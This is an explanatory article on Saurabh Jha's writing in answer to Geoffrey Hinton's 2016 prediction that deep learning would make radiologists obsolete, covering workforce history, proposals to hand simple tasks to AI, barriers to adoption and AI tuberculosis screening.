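# Saurabh Jha's responses to Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists

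## Hinton's 2016 prediction and the radiologist who answered it

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI. In October 2016 he told a conference audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Saurabh Jha, a heart and chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has written about AI and his profession ever since. He has mostly held that AI would change the job without ending it. But he has also urged radiologists to give up simple work, and in 2025 he argued that AI should read chest X-rays on its own. He answers Hinton by name in some of his texts and addresses the general forecast that AI would make radiologists redundant in others.

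### Reading images, by person and by machine

A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Radiologists look for anything abnormal, then weigh what they find against the patient's history and other tests before writing a report for the doctor who requested the scan. Some also carry out procedures, using live images to guide a needle or catheter.

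Most radiologists in the United States train for six years after medical school, with one year as an intern, four in residency and one in a fellowship, according to Yee in *Should radiology residency be reduced to 3 years?* Residency is paid specialist training, and the number of places limits the supply of new radiologists.

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on examples, in this case labelled medical images. A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The network passes these numbers through its layers and produces a score, such as how likely tuberculosis is. At first the scores are useless. But each training image has a label recording whether the patient had the disease, and after a wrong score an algorithm calculates how much each of the network's internal settings contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After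 many rounds, the network has learned patterns associated with the disease without anyone writing rules for them.

Researchers at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia published an early medical example the year after Hinton spoke. According to Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?*, they collected 1,007 chest X-rays from people with and without active tuberculosis, used 68% to train two networks and 17% to check the training, and held back the remaining 150 for testing. Together, the two networks were 96% accurate on the test images.

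Accuracy alone can mislead. If 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and ten of them have tuberculosis, a program that called everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but miss all ten cases. Radiologists therefore prefer two measures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or algorithm flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. In the same group, an algorithm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find nine of the ten cases but also flag 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only one in twelve of the people it flagged would have tuberculosis.

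### What Hinton said

Hinton made the prediction on 27 October 2016 at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", an event held by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. About 600 delegates attended, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). Hinton was on a panel about the research frontier with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. He opened with a brief aside about radiology, then moved on to new models of artificial neurons.

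Hinton said in 2016 that anyone working as a radiologist was "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" and had not yet looked down. In the Road Runner cartoons, the coyote falls only when he notices there is no ground under him. "People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, since it would get far more experience than they could. He then added a hedge, which The New Republic quotes and many retellings omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

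A video of Hinton's remarks survives, and the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, gives the line about training in the same words. Zhang (2017), who was also there, remembered something slightly different. *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* describes a joke Hinton often made, in which he told students to avoid radiology because the jobs would be gone in five years. The video is more reliable because Zhang was summarising a long panel and invited corrections. In the video, Hinton talks about machines doing better than radiologists but does not explicitly say that jobs will disappear.

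Later accounts differ on where Hinton made the remark. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* mistakenly calls it a tweet. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalled only a lecture at a hospital and said he had not thought of it as a public statement. He may have been remembering a different day, because he told the Toronto audience that he had already made the remark at a hospital, where it had not gone down too well.

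Gans recalls no one on stage in Toronto pushing back on Hinton's prediction, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* notes that Sutton can be seen nodding in the video. Bengio's joke during the panel that "Serious scientists don't give timeline" was about machines that hold conversations, not Hinton's prediction.

### Four claims

Hinton's few sentences contain four claims, and each needs different evidence:

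1. AI will read medical images better than radiologists.
2. This will happen in five to ten years, which means between late 2021 and late 2026.
3. Radiologists will then not be needed.
4. Training should therefore stop now.

Hinton only implied that radiologists would not be needed, by comparing them to the coyote already over the edge of the cliff. The essay *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* objects to press coverage saying he confidently predicted that radiologists would be replaced, and the objection is fair if we take his words literally. Still, his advice to stop training radiologists makes little sense unless the need for them is about to collapse, so it seems reasonable to hold him to the claim.

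Much of the later argument depends on the difference between replacement, in which a machine does the work and the job disappears, and displacement, in which people lose some tasks to a machine but keep a job made of other tasks. Better image reading by machines leads fairly directly to displacement. Predicting replacement also requires assuming that reading images is more or less the whole job, or that nobody will want a physician to check the machine.

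Gans similarly distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his prescription. In Gans's account, the prediction that AI will perform the diagnostic task without needing human intervention was within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription to stop training radiologists depends on many things outside it. Gans thinks scientists often extrapolate from what they know to calls for action that they do not fully understand.

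Gans's version of the prediction is a bit stronger than what Hinton said, because Gans describes autonomous reading, where software interprets an image and issues the report with no radiologist checking it. Software could outperform radiologists on a test and still reach hospitals only as assistive AI, whose output a radiologist must check before a report goes out.

Gans, drawing on an essay by the writer Deena Mousa, says diagnosis takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025) estimates that performing and interpreting studies takes two thirds. His category includes procedures, which explains some of the gap, and his estimate rests on only two small studies, one of 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals and one of a single fellow. By either estimate, radiologists spend a good part of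 their working week on other tasks, such as deciding how to scan a patient or talking to other doctors.

Gans admits that he found Hinton's argument compelling on the day. But before the outcome was known, he and his co-authors looked at what radiologists do for their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine, perhaps based on information it does not have. They allowed that other specialists, or people in a new kind of job, might fill these roles instead of radiologists.

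The advice about training also had a timing problem. A doctor who started as an intern in 2017 would finish a fellowship in 2023, two years after Hinton's earlier date, so if he was right, much of that effort would be wasted. But if he was wrong and training had stopped, hospitals would not notice the shortage until the early 2020s, and training replacements would take another six years. Even someone who thought the forecast was likely to be right therefore had a reason to keep some training going. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the United States was short of radiologists by 2026. Hinton had by then conceded that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis.

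### Why people believed it

The forecast looked plausible in 2016. Neural networks had overtaken older methods of image recognition a few years earlier, partly through Hinton's work. The Economist's *Automation and anxiety*, published that June, called medical imaging an obvious use of deep learning, citing its "superhuman prowess at certain forms of image recognition" and the large sets of labelled images available for training. Hinton's point about experience also has some merit, since a network can train on more scans than a radiologist will see in a career, and what it learns can be copied to every hospital.

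There were also reasons for doubt at the time. Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, recalls that American radiologists had already bought an earlier generation of software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms, encouraged by extra payments for using it. A large study in 2015 found that the software had not made them noticeably more accurate. He also points out that one catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings. Even a very accurate network built for a single question about tuberculosis covers very little of that range.

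Hinton had plenty of company. Langlotz says the hype peaked in 2016, and the list is impressive:

- In September Ziad Obermeyer of Harvard and Ezekiel Emanuel, a colleague of Jha's at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists". They expected disruption in "years rather than decades", as AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016) reported.
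- Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, told The Economist that a radiologist might be in more danger of replacement by a machine than the radiologist's own executive assistant.
- Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that most professional work breaks down into routine tasks, and that machines would replace many doctors.
- President Obama said that radiologists were already losing their jobs to AI. HealthManagement's *Do AI and machine learning herald the end of radiology?* (2018) replied that this had not happened as far as its author knew.

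Obermeyer and Emanuel's wording is the most careful of these, since displacing much of the work is compatible with keeping the profession.

### Jha and the glut of radiologists

Jha told Diagnostic Imaging that he had wanted to be a particle physicist until Maxwell's equations put him off. He went into medicine and trained in surgery in Britain, then worked in a remote outpost in Australia, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Saurabh Jha, MBBS, MRCS, MS*. He gave up surgery because, he said, "I like to diagnose problems and let others fix them". He did his radiology residency and fellowship at Penn, where he is now a professor and heads cardiovascular imaging, according to Penn Medicine's *Saurabh Jha, MD*.

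He is at least as well known for arguing. Jha has been a contributing editor of The Health Care Blog, has posted as @RogueRad, and has hosted Radiology Firing Line, a podcast of the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. He and his colleague Mitch Schnall present a later podcast, Penn Medicine's *Keeping up with the Radiologists*, which is billed as discussing "the robots which are supposed to replace us". One of his long-running subjects is overdiagnosis, the detection of real abnormalities that would never have harmed the patient.

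Before 2016 he was also writing about a different threat to radiologists' jobs. Hinton's "plenty of radiologists already" would have sounded right to many young radiologists, because the job market had been poor for years. In 2001 academic radiology departments had more than five vacancies each on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and the figure later fell below two. Residency programmes kept growing anyway. Sharafinski, Nussbaum and Jha (2016), in *Supply/Demand in Radiology*, traced the cycle through the national system that matches medical graduates to residencies:

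| Year | Residency places | Applicants per place | Places filled by US graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,154 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 1998 | 843 | 1.3 | 67% |
| 2001 | 875 | 1.7 | 84% |
| 2009 | 1,095 | 1.4 | 87% |
| 2015 | 1,156 | 1.0 | 56% |

American students had evidently noticed the shortage of jobs, and they began to avoid the field well before Hinton told anyone to.

In 2013 Jha was optimistic about the job market. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Job Market Will Improve, Eventually*, he told trainees that demand for scans would hold up, that practices could get only so much more work from their existing staff, and that older radiologists would retire. Nine months later, in January 2014, he was gloomier. "There are too many radiologists," he wrote in *Should residency spots in radiology be reduced?*, explaining that abundance lowers their price much as it lowers the price of a kebab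 in Times Square. Programmes had expanded to fix a real shortage, and the extra trainees were finishing just as growth in imaging slowed and Medicare cut its payments. Some were taking second fellowships because they could not find work.

Jha proposed cutting residency places, even though a cut would take five or six years to have an effect. If planners had to err, he preferred too few radiologists to too many, because a country can bring in doctors trained abroad more easily than it can find work for surplus ones. But he had little faith in any forecast of labour demand, including his own. He wrote that such forecasts were "no more reliable than phrenology" and that cutting places could cause a shortage later. Others doubted the remedy, and in June 2014 AuntMinnie's *Geography may be key to balancing radiologist workforce* reported on a paper whose authors preferred to correct regional imbalances.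 Jha's position still hardened, and in November 2015 Segovis, Jha and Lall published *Radiology Residency Spots Should Be Drastically and Immediately Reduced*.

A year before the Toronto conference, Jha was himself calling for fewer trainees. The 2014 article does not mention AI. He wanted the supply of radiologists to match the available jobs, not to stop training them altogether. The shortage of the 2020s supports his warning about forecasts more than his proposed cuts.

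He did have one worry closer to Hinton's. In the Diagnostic Imaging interview, which he gave while still an assistant professor, he wondered whether people who read medical images would need a medical degree in 20 years. His concern was standardisation. He said radiologists are valuable because images are uncertain and somebody has to exercise judgment, and a profession that reduces its work to a user manual should expect others to follow the manual. He also advised colleagues who hedged every report for fear of missing something to improve their specificity and learn to call healthy people healthy.

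## 2016 to 2021: Jha argues that radiologists should hand over simple tasks

On 29 November 2016, about a month after Hinton spoke in Toronto, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published online a short opinion article by Jha and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Translational Science Institute in California. The article probably wasn't a reply to Hinton. Journals usually need more than a month to review and edit an article, and neither man mentioned Hinton in a long joint interview about it that December. Others were already making similar forecasts, including Obermeyer and Emanuel in September.

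### The argument in JAMA

Jha and Topol thought that reports of computers replacing radiologists might be exaggerated, but that radiologists should still prepare to work alongside AI. Their argument starts with the volume of images, since a CT scan of several body parts after a serious accident gives a radiologist about 4,000 to view, according to *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'*, HealthManagement's summary of the article. In the December interview, Diagnostic Imaging's *Q&A* (2016), Jha said that reading a chest X-ray used to be an art because the image was ambiguous and required a subjective call. CT shows disease more clearly but produces far more to look through, and Jha believed much of this looking took little thought and could be automated.

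Jha and Topol then argued that a radiologist's job is to provide medical information, and that the image is only a means to it. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, do much the same with microscope slides. On this view, radiologists can stop extracting some of the information themselves without giving up their job.

Jha and Topol suggested handing over two tasks. One was looking for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, on screening CT scans. They wrote that nobody needs a radiology residency, or even a medical degree, to detect these nodules. The other was reading portable chest X-rays in intensive care to confirm that support lines are in the right position. They called radiologists "overtrained" for this task.

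They advised that radiologists who want to avoid replacement "must allow themselves to be displaced by computers." Freiherr (2017), in *Must Radiologists Be Prepared To Delegate ... To Smart Machines?*, wrote that under this arrangement machines take the routine work and radiologists get more time for the difficult cases where their expertise matters.

The article's most radical proposal was to merge radiology and pathology into one discipline of "information specialists", who would manage the information AI extracts from images and tissue. They would interpret the important results, advise on whether another test is worthwhile, and combine the information for the treating doctor. According to AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?*, the training Jha and Topol had in mind would take no longer than today's, because the new specialists would need only the visual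 skills that AI lacked, plus enough physics to improve poor images. They would study data science, genomics and biometrics instead. Jha and Topol imagined one specialist handling screening for an entire African town.

As an example of the work, Jha described to Diagnostic Imaging a young athlete who faints and whose ECG shows a pattern that occurs in a disease of the heart muscle. The specialist would compare the ECG with scans, genetic results and data from wearable devices, then judge whether it was a real warning or a false alarm. Jha complained that radiologists at the time tended to look at the image and name a condition without that context.

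In the interview, Jha asked whether this work needed a separate specialist, or whether machines and the doctors who see patients might be enough. He answered that there is too much information for any one clinician to master, so there will be a role "if it's carefully crafted". That is a weak defence, because software that can extract information may also learn to combine it. In 2025, Langlotz wrote that several laboratories and companies were building AI tools to summarise a patient's history from the medical record, although nobody had yet published data on how much time they saved radiologists.

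Topol sounded more worried than Jha. He told Diagnostic Imaging that medicine was in effect heading towards replacing radiologists unless somebody worked out how to combine people with machines. Jha's timescale was much longer than Hinton's five or ten years. He said people could quibble about whether it would take 20 years or 40, but radiologists had to accept that their role would change.

In *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors, who were sympathetic critics of Hinton, also raised the idea of a merged specialty. They mentioned a combined radiologist and pathologist as one job that might emerge, perhaps analysing a biopsy immediately after the scan.

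### Are the simple tasks simple?

Sarah Conway, a radiologist, objected within months. She had just attended the 2016 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. She wrote that speakers from outside the field kept announcing there that computers would replace radiologists, and that alarmed residents emailed and called their departments. In *The Radiologisaurus* (Conway, 2017), she quoted Jha and Topol's passage on nodules and portable X-rays and rejected both examples.

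She pointed out that portable chest X-rays come from some of the sickest patients in the hospital. A radiologist who checks the position of a line also looks at everything else in the image. Finding a nodule on a chest CT is only a small part of diagnosing the patient.

Parts of her essay are weak. She blames the enthusiasm for AI on insurers and investors who want cheaper labour, and her evidence that computers make mistakes includes a friend's misread ECG. She asserts, without support, that no computer can replace a radiologist without a drop in quality. Jha and Topol could reply that they called only the detection of nodules simple, and that they wanted radiologists to keep judging what a nodule means for the patient.

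But her point about the portable X-ray is good. Checking whether a line is in the right place may be easy, but the same image may show a collapsed lung that nobody asked about. If a hospital hands the easy question to software and still needs someone to look at the image, it saves very little. To replace the radiologist altogether, the software must also be able to rule out any other problem, which is much harder.

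Jha later gave some support to this objection. He appeared on a Pushkin podcast about ten years after Hinton's prediction, and the company lists "Why diagnosing a normal scan is harder than diagnosing disease" among his topics. Most people who have a screening scan are healthy, so whoever reads the scans mostly has to recognise normal ones. Jha had already asked in the December 2016 interview how likely it would be for a healthy person to be misdiagnosed as ill.

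Langlotz thinks software that marks abnormalities can speed up searches for findings such as lung nodules, but that radiologists then lose time checking its false alarms. For CT and other scans beyond plain X-rays, his central assumption is that the two effects cancel out. He expects much more from what he calls delegation, where AI picks out studies that need no human reader. He assumes delegation could remove 50% of the time spent interpreting mammograms and 40% for plain X-rays, but only 3% for everything else, a figure he describes as speculative. By these estimates, Jha and Topol's plan works best where radiologists stop looking at the image entirely, and their CT example looks less promising than their X-ray example.

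### The 2018 follow-up

Jha and Topol developed the proposal in February 2018 in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. They accepted that AI would help radiologists work faster, but thought its larger effect would be to turn them into managers of information. According to AuntMinnie, they wanted radiologists to refuse to interpret advanced scans without other information about the patient, such as history and laboratory results. They also wanted radiologists to advise doctors on which scans to order, read some cases jointly with pathologists, and eventually join other doctors in seeing patients.

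All this takes time, and the authors proposed that radiologists make time by giving up simple work even before AI was ready. They suggested that technologists, the staff who operate the scanners, could interpret portable X-rays "until AI is able and willing". Their case rested partly on what machines could do, but they also thought that radiologists were too expensive for some of their work, whoever or whatever took it over.

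Residents would read fewer head CTs, portable chest X-rays and scans for blood clots in the lungs, and would not need to be as good at reading them as their predecessors. Jha and Topol were willing to shorten the time residents spent on neuroradiology and on Jha's own specialties, chest and heart imaging. They hoped for a new residency in managing medical information, and thought change would have to begin immediately to produce results in 15 years, around 2033.

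Training radiologists less in simple tasks could make them worse at supervising the software that does those tasks. A radiologist who has read thousands of ordinary head CTs knows what normal variation looks like, and may notice when software gets it wrong. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) distinguish between losing an ability through lack of practice and never acquiring it, which they call "never-skilling". They consider it an open question whether either will happen to radiology trainees. If either does, Jha and Topol's information specialists would depend on AI more than today's radiologists do and be worse at catching its errors.

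In 2018 Jha introduced a podcast, *Will Computers Really Replace Radiologists?*, by remarking that there was "hope, hype and hysteria" about AI. *Automation and Radiology—Part 2* (Jha, 2020) completed his two-part essay for *Academic Radiology*.

### The incremental foe

In February 2021 Jha was more pessimistic about handing work over to AI. The *American Journal of Roentgenology* published a pair of opposing articles on whether AI that interprets images would be a friend or a foe. Jha and Frank Lexa, a radiologist in Pittsburgh, wrote "The Radiologist's Incremental Foe", which argued that it would be a foe.

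They described a gradual takeover that radiologists would welcome at first. AI would start by making the department more efficient, improving scheduling and the choice of how to scan each patient. As it improved, it would become a second reader that catches what the radiologist misses. Ridley's *AI for image interpretation* quotes them as saying that radiologists "will be pleased with their new faceless apprentices". Eventually the balance between radiologist and AI would reverse, and change would speed up.

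The process starts with what Jha and Topol had recommended, as radiologists gladly give up the dullest 10% of their work. But Lexa and Jha saw no reason why software that can do 10% should not go on to do 20%, 30% and then 40%. At 50%, independent practices would have little incentive to hire, and corporate employers would decide they needed fewer radiologists. They expected corporate practices, hospitals and companies that read scans remotely to adopt AI first. They also thought other specialists might buy the software and do without radiologists. For example, a neurology group that is paid a fixed sum for a patient's whole treatment could use AI to help its own doctors read brain scans, and keep the radiologist's share of the payment.

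Randy Miles and Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital argued the opposite side. They thought AI could reduce errors, move urgent cases to the front of the queue, and clear low-risk scans without a human reader. Radiologists would spend the time saved on image-guided procedures, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors, which might also relieve the fatigue and stress that contribute to mistakes. AI that reads scans well on its own could also help places with few radiologists. Miles and Lehman thought the hype about AI eliminating radiologists was already fading, and they wanted radiologists closely involved in deciding how hospitals use AI.

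This is close to what Jha had argued with Topol in 2016, when they wrote that radiologists "need not fear artificial intelligence" and that automation tends to redefine jobs more than destroy them. Five years later, Jha warned that the same process could put radiologists out of work. Paired articles encourage authors to pick a side, which may account for some of the change in tone. His remedy also changed little. Lexa and Jha wanted radiologists to go "beyond the pixel" and concentrate on patients, referring doctors and whatever else AI cannot do. They warned that radiologists who work like robots are easier for robots to replace.

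Lexa and Jha's step from 10% to 40% is not a proof, because the first tenth of the work is presumably the easiest to automate, and AI that can do it may still fail on rare diseases or confusing scans. But Jha and Topol had given no reason to expect automation to stop at simple tasks, and AI has improved a great deal since 2016.

### Would enough work remain?

Displacement leads to fewer radiologists only if work disappears faster than new work arrives. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work on each scan and the number of scans grows by a fraction *g*, the work left for radiologists is (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) times today's amount. It stays the same when *g* = *s*/(1 − *s*). Langlotz reports that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade. The last column below assumes an exact doubling every ten years.

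| Share of work taken by AI | Growth in scans needed to keep the same number of radiologists | Years of growth at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 25% | 3.2 |
| 30% | 43% | 5.1 |
| 40% | 67% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 10 |

So if AI takes ten years to take over half the work, radiologists could keep their numbers without finding a new role. Lexa and Jha's "slow incremental takeover" threatens jobs much less than a fast one would. But the later steps are harder to offset. To keep the same number of radiologists as AI's share rose from 80% to 90%, the number of scans would have to double again, to ten times today's.

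Langlotz projects that AI will cut the hours radiologists need to work by 33% in five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He expects growth in imaging to more than offset this, but his figures suggest a closer balance. If scans double every ten years, they rise 41% in five, and a 33% cut would then leave about 5% fewer hours than now. A 14% cut would leave radiologists with 22% more work, and a 49% cut with 28% less. Langlotz says his projected savings are probably towards the upper end, since few organisations will adopt every tool, and a country short of radiologists could easily absorb a 5% drop. But his model relies on many personal estimates, so job losses are hard to rule out.

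Measured savings have been smaller so far. Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands compared 39,323 chest CT scans from the year before and the year after it introduced AI. According to AuntMinnie, the median reporting time fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, which would save about half of one full-time radiologist's work at a typical hospital's volume. Reporting on emergency scans took 7.1% longer.

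Jha's other answer is that radiologists can fill the time with consultation. In the two small studies that Langlotz averaged, radiologists spent 3.3% of their time talking to the clinicians treating the patient and 0.2% talking to patients, or about 80 minutes and five minutes of a 40-hour week. There may well be room for more of both, and patients might benefit. But somebody has to pay for it, and an employer who has just bought software to save radiologists' time may prefer to employ fewer of them.

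Beger and colleagues disagree about what will happen to the profession by 2035. Amine Korchi, a radiologist, expects AI to create enough new demand for imaging that the profession grows, a view the three trace to Jha and Topol's idea of the radiologist as an information specialist. Jan Beger, who works for the scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists with better and more demanding jobs. Christoph Agten, also a radiologist, thinks the profession will split. A few specialists would handle the hardest cases and oversee the AI, others would do procedures, and a large remote workforce would check AI output for little more than a resident's pay.

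Some of their readers objected to the forecasts of fewer jobs, noting that digital image storage and voice recognition had made radiologists faster and that departments had used the time saved to read more scans. Agten's forecast has the least evidence behind it, as the three acknowledge, because no one yet uses autonomous reading on the scale it requires. It is also the closest to Lexa and Jha's fear that employers would come to treat radiologists as "faceless commodities". Under this forecast, radiologists could keep their jobs but lose much of what made those jobs worth having.

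## 2020 to 2024: Jha explains why radiologists were still needed

The gradual takeover that Lexa and Jha described could begin only once radiologists were using AI, and in 2020 few were. That year Jha examined the reasons in an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, written with Ulysses Isidro, who was studying medicine and business at the university. Isidro and Jha (2020) recalled Hinton's warning against training more radiologists and asked, "Where are the robot radiologists?" They noted that the AI vendors at the previous year's big radiology meeting in Chicago had been in the basement.

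### Why radiologists did not buy AI

By then, start-ups had raised more than $500 million, and the industry had stopped threatening to replace radiologists. It was selling assistive AI, mostly software that looked for particular findings such as bleeding in the brain. Isidro and Jha thought the vendors had failed to convince most radiologists that they needed it.

One obstacle was that Medicare and private insurers did not pay for the use of AI. Isidro and Jha saw little chance of that changing without good evidence that AI improved care or cut costs. The software also had to fit into PACS, the system used to store and view scans, because radiologists would not want to switch between programs all day. But Isidro and Jha thought the biggest obstacle was that radiologists already worked at close to full speed and feared AI would slow them down, which mattered more than their fear of losing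 jobs.

Liability for AI's mistakes was also unclear. In a 2020 essay for the health news site STAT, *Can you sue an algorithm for malpractice?*, Jha imagined a patient who dies after AI misses pneumonia on an X-ray, according to Healthcare IT News' *Can AI be held liable for mistaken diagnoses?* A hospital that had built the algorithm would probably be liable. If the hospital had bought it, responsibility would be harder to divide, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*.

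These obstacles have little to do with how well AI reads images. Insurers can decide to pay, courts can settle who is liable, and vendors can write better software. The obstacles therefore explain why AI spread slowly, but they are weak evidence that radiologists will always be needed. However, they persisted into 2025, when Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar discussed poor incentives, unclear workflows and liability, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

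Isidro and Jha warned that the market for radiology AI was "at risk of extinction or irrelevance". The warning of extinction was too gloomy, but irrelevance was closer to the truth. Perrone (2024), in *Some of the AI techniques are so good*, reported for the Associated Press that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 medical algorithms, over three quarters of them for radiology. He also cited an estimate that only 2% of radiology practices used them.

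Jha and Isidro suggested that vendors might adapt their products for other doctors, such as emergency physicians and neurologists, until radiologists accepted them. But soon afterwards, in February 2021, Jha and Lexa described neurologists reading brain scans with AI as a threat to radiologists' income.

### The helper who will not drive

Jha explained the problem of speed to Perrone by likening assistive AI to someone who offers to help you drive, then looks over your shoulder and points out everything on the road. "If you want to help me drive then you take over the driving," he said.

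An invented example shows what he meant. Suppose a department has 1,000 scans, 20 of which show disease, and its AI has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The AI flags 19 of the 20 diseased patients, but also 98 of the 980 healthy ones. About five in six of its 117 alarms are therefore false, and 883 scans are left unflagged. Suppose also that a radiologist needs three minutes to read a scan and one more minute to deal with an alarm.

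| How the department works | Scans a radiologist reads | Radiologist's time | Diseased scans no radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 50 hours | 0 |
| AI assists, radiologist reads everything | 1,000 | 52 hours | 0 |
| AI clears unflagged scans alone | 117 | 8 hours | 1 |

Assistive AI adds two hours to the radiologist's work. The extra time may be worthwhile if the AI finds disease that the radiologist would have missed, but the software would have to save seven seconds per scan to offset those two hours. When AI clears scans alone, the radiologist's time falls by 84%, but the AI reports the scan of one patient with disease as normal.

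A radiologist might have missed that patient too. But as long as it is unclear who would be responsible for the mistake, radiologists have good reason to check all 1,000 scans themselves. Perrone expected this double-checking to cancel much of the promised saving. Jha told him that only an extremely accurate and reliable algorithm would let radiologists stop checking the scans. AI would have to improve to meet that standard, but if it did, it would take over much of the work Hinton had in mind.

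Assistive AI can save time by replacing a second human reader. This saving isn't available to practices where only one radiologist reads each scan, but European hospitals usually have two read each mammogram. According to Wachter in *Premature Autopsy*, a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women used AI to sort the scans first. One radiologist signed off on those classified as benign, and the usual two read the suspicious ones. Radiologists in the AI group found 20% more cancers with 44% less reading.

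Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, repeats Jha's driving comparison and cites a survey of 6,726 radiologists in China. The burnout rate was 20% higher among those who used AI. Perhaps AI gave them more to check, but radiologists who were already exhausted may also have been more eager to try it.

### A perfect score

Jha had already examined the technology more closely in a series about Qure.ai, a Mumbai start-up that trains algorithms to read chest X-rays. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Tuberculosis, Part 1*, Jha (2019) writes that Hinton "famously predicted radiologists' extinction", which is stronger than Hinton's actual words. Jha also describes a puzzling result from the company. When Preetham Sreenivas, who led the X-ray team, tested the algorithm on images from a new hospital, its AUC jumped from 0.84 to 1.

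AUC combines sensitivity and specificity across all the thresholds at which an algorithm could flag a patient as diseased. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the algorithm scores every diseased patient higher than every healthy one. Sreenivas was suspicious because algorithms normally do worse at a new hospital, where the machines, settings and patients differ from those in their training data.

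His team spent the evening going through the images. In the second part of *Artificial Intelligence vs. Tuberculosis*, Jha recounts how he stared at the lungs and saw nothing odd until an engineer told him to look at the corners. The hospital had marked every abnormal X-ray "PA" and left the normal ones unmarked, and the algorithm was detecting the letters. The engineer compared it to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner.

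Hinton expected deep learning to do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. Qure.ai eventually collected 2.5 million chest X-rays, but a network learns whatever best predicts the label, which may have nothing to do with disease. The engineers caught one such shortcut because the score was impossibly good. A shortcut that raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88 might have looked like progress.

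The labels were a problem too. The team could not check millions of medical records, so it took the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and radiologists often disagree. For the final test, three radiologists read each X-ray, and the majority's reading counted as correct. The algorithm reached an AUC of 0.92 for telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones. Individual radiologists did better, but as Jha points out, they had helped set the answers. This is a poor way to find out whether AI can outperform radiologists, because every disagreement with the majority counts as a mistake.

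The three radiologists had a simple rule, based on the heart's width, for deciding whether it was enlarged, and they agreed on this 92% of the time. They agreed only 85% of the time that an X-ray was normal. Jha says radiologists hedge more when they think an image is normal. He explains part of the difficulty by comparing X-rays with photographs of cats. A program that finds a cat can ignore the sofa. One abnormality is likewise enough to call a chest X-ray abnormal, but a radiologist has to search the whole image before calling it normal.

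Some of the difficulties he described were temporary. A chest X-ray can measure 4,096 pixels on each side, and Qure.ai had to shrink its images to 256, which made some blood vessels look like nodules. Faster computers can handle larger images. Better labels are harder to get, since doctors cannot remove a piece of lung just to check a radiologist's opinion.

### Where there are no radiologists to replace

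Qure.ai's founders first asked radiologists what they wanted from AI. The radiologists made specialised requests, such as measuring knee cartilage, and none suggested tuberculosis. The founders eventually decided that their customers were people who needed a radiologist but would settle for AI. At a hospital in Vellore, in southern India, a chest physician told Jha that some X-rays had gone unread for weeks, including ones that showed collapsed lungs or cancer. Pooja Rao, one of the founders, told Jha that much of the world has no radiologists for AI to replace.

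Tuberculosis also suits AI because a separate test can check the alarms. Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA in a sample, has a specificity of 98% and gives a result in two hours. In 2019 each cartridge cost $10 to $20, too much for mass screening. If the 1,000 scans in the invented example were X-rays from a tuberculosis survey, a clinic that tested only the 117 flagged people would spend $1,170 to $2,340 on cartridges, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for testing everyone. The clinic would spend some of that money on false alarms, but a radiologist wouldn't have to review them.

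The World Health Organization accepted AI for detecting tuberculosis in its 2021 guidelines, according to RSTMH's *Unleashing the transformative role of Artificial Intelligence in tuberculosis control*. In *Of AI, Radiology, and Africa*, Jha (2022) described portable X-ray machines with built-in algorithms that produce a report on the spot. The machines can be used in places like north-eastern Nigeria, where few doctors dare to travel, and they do not need PACS, which many Nigerian hospitals lack. Public health agencies were buying them with money from donors such as the Gates Foundation and the Global Fund.

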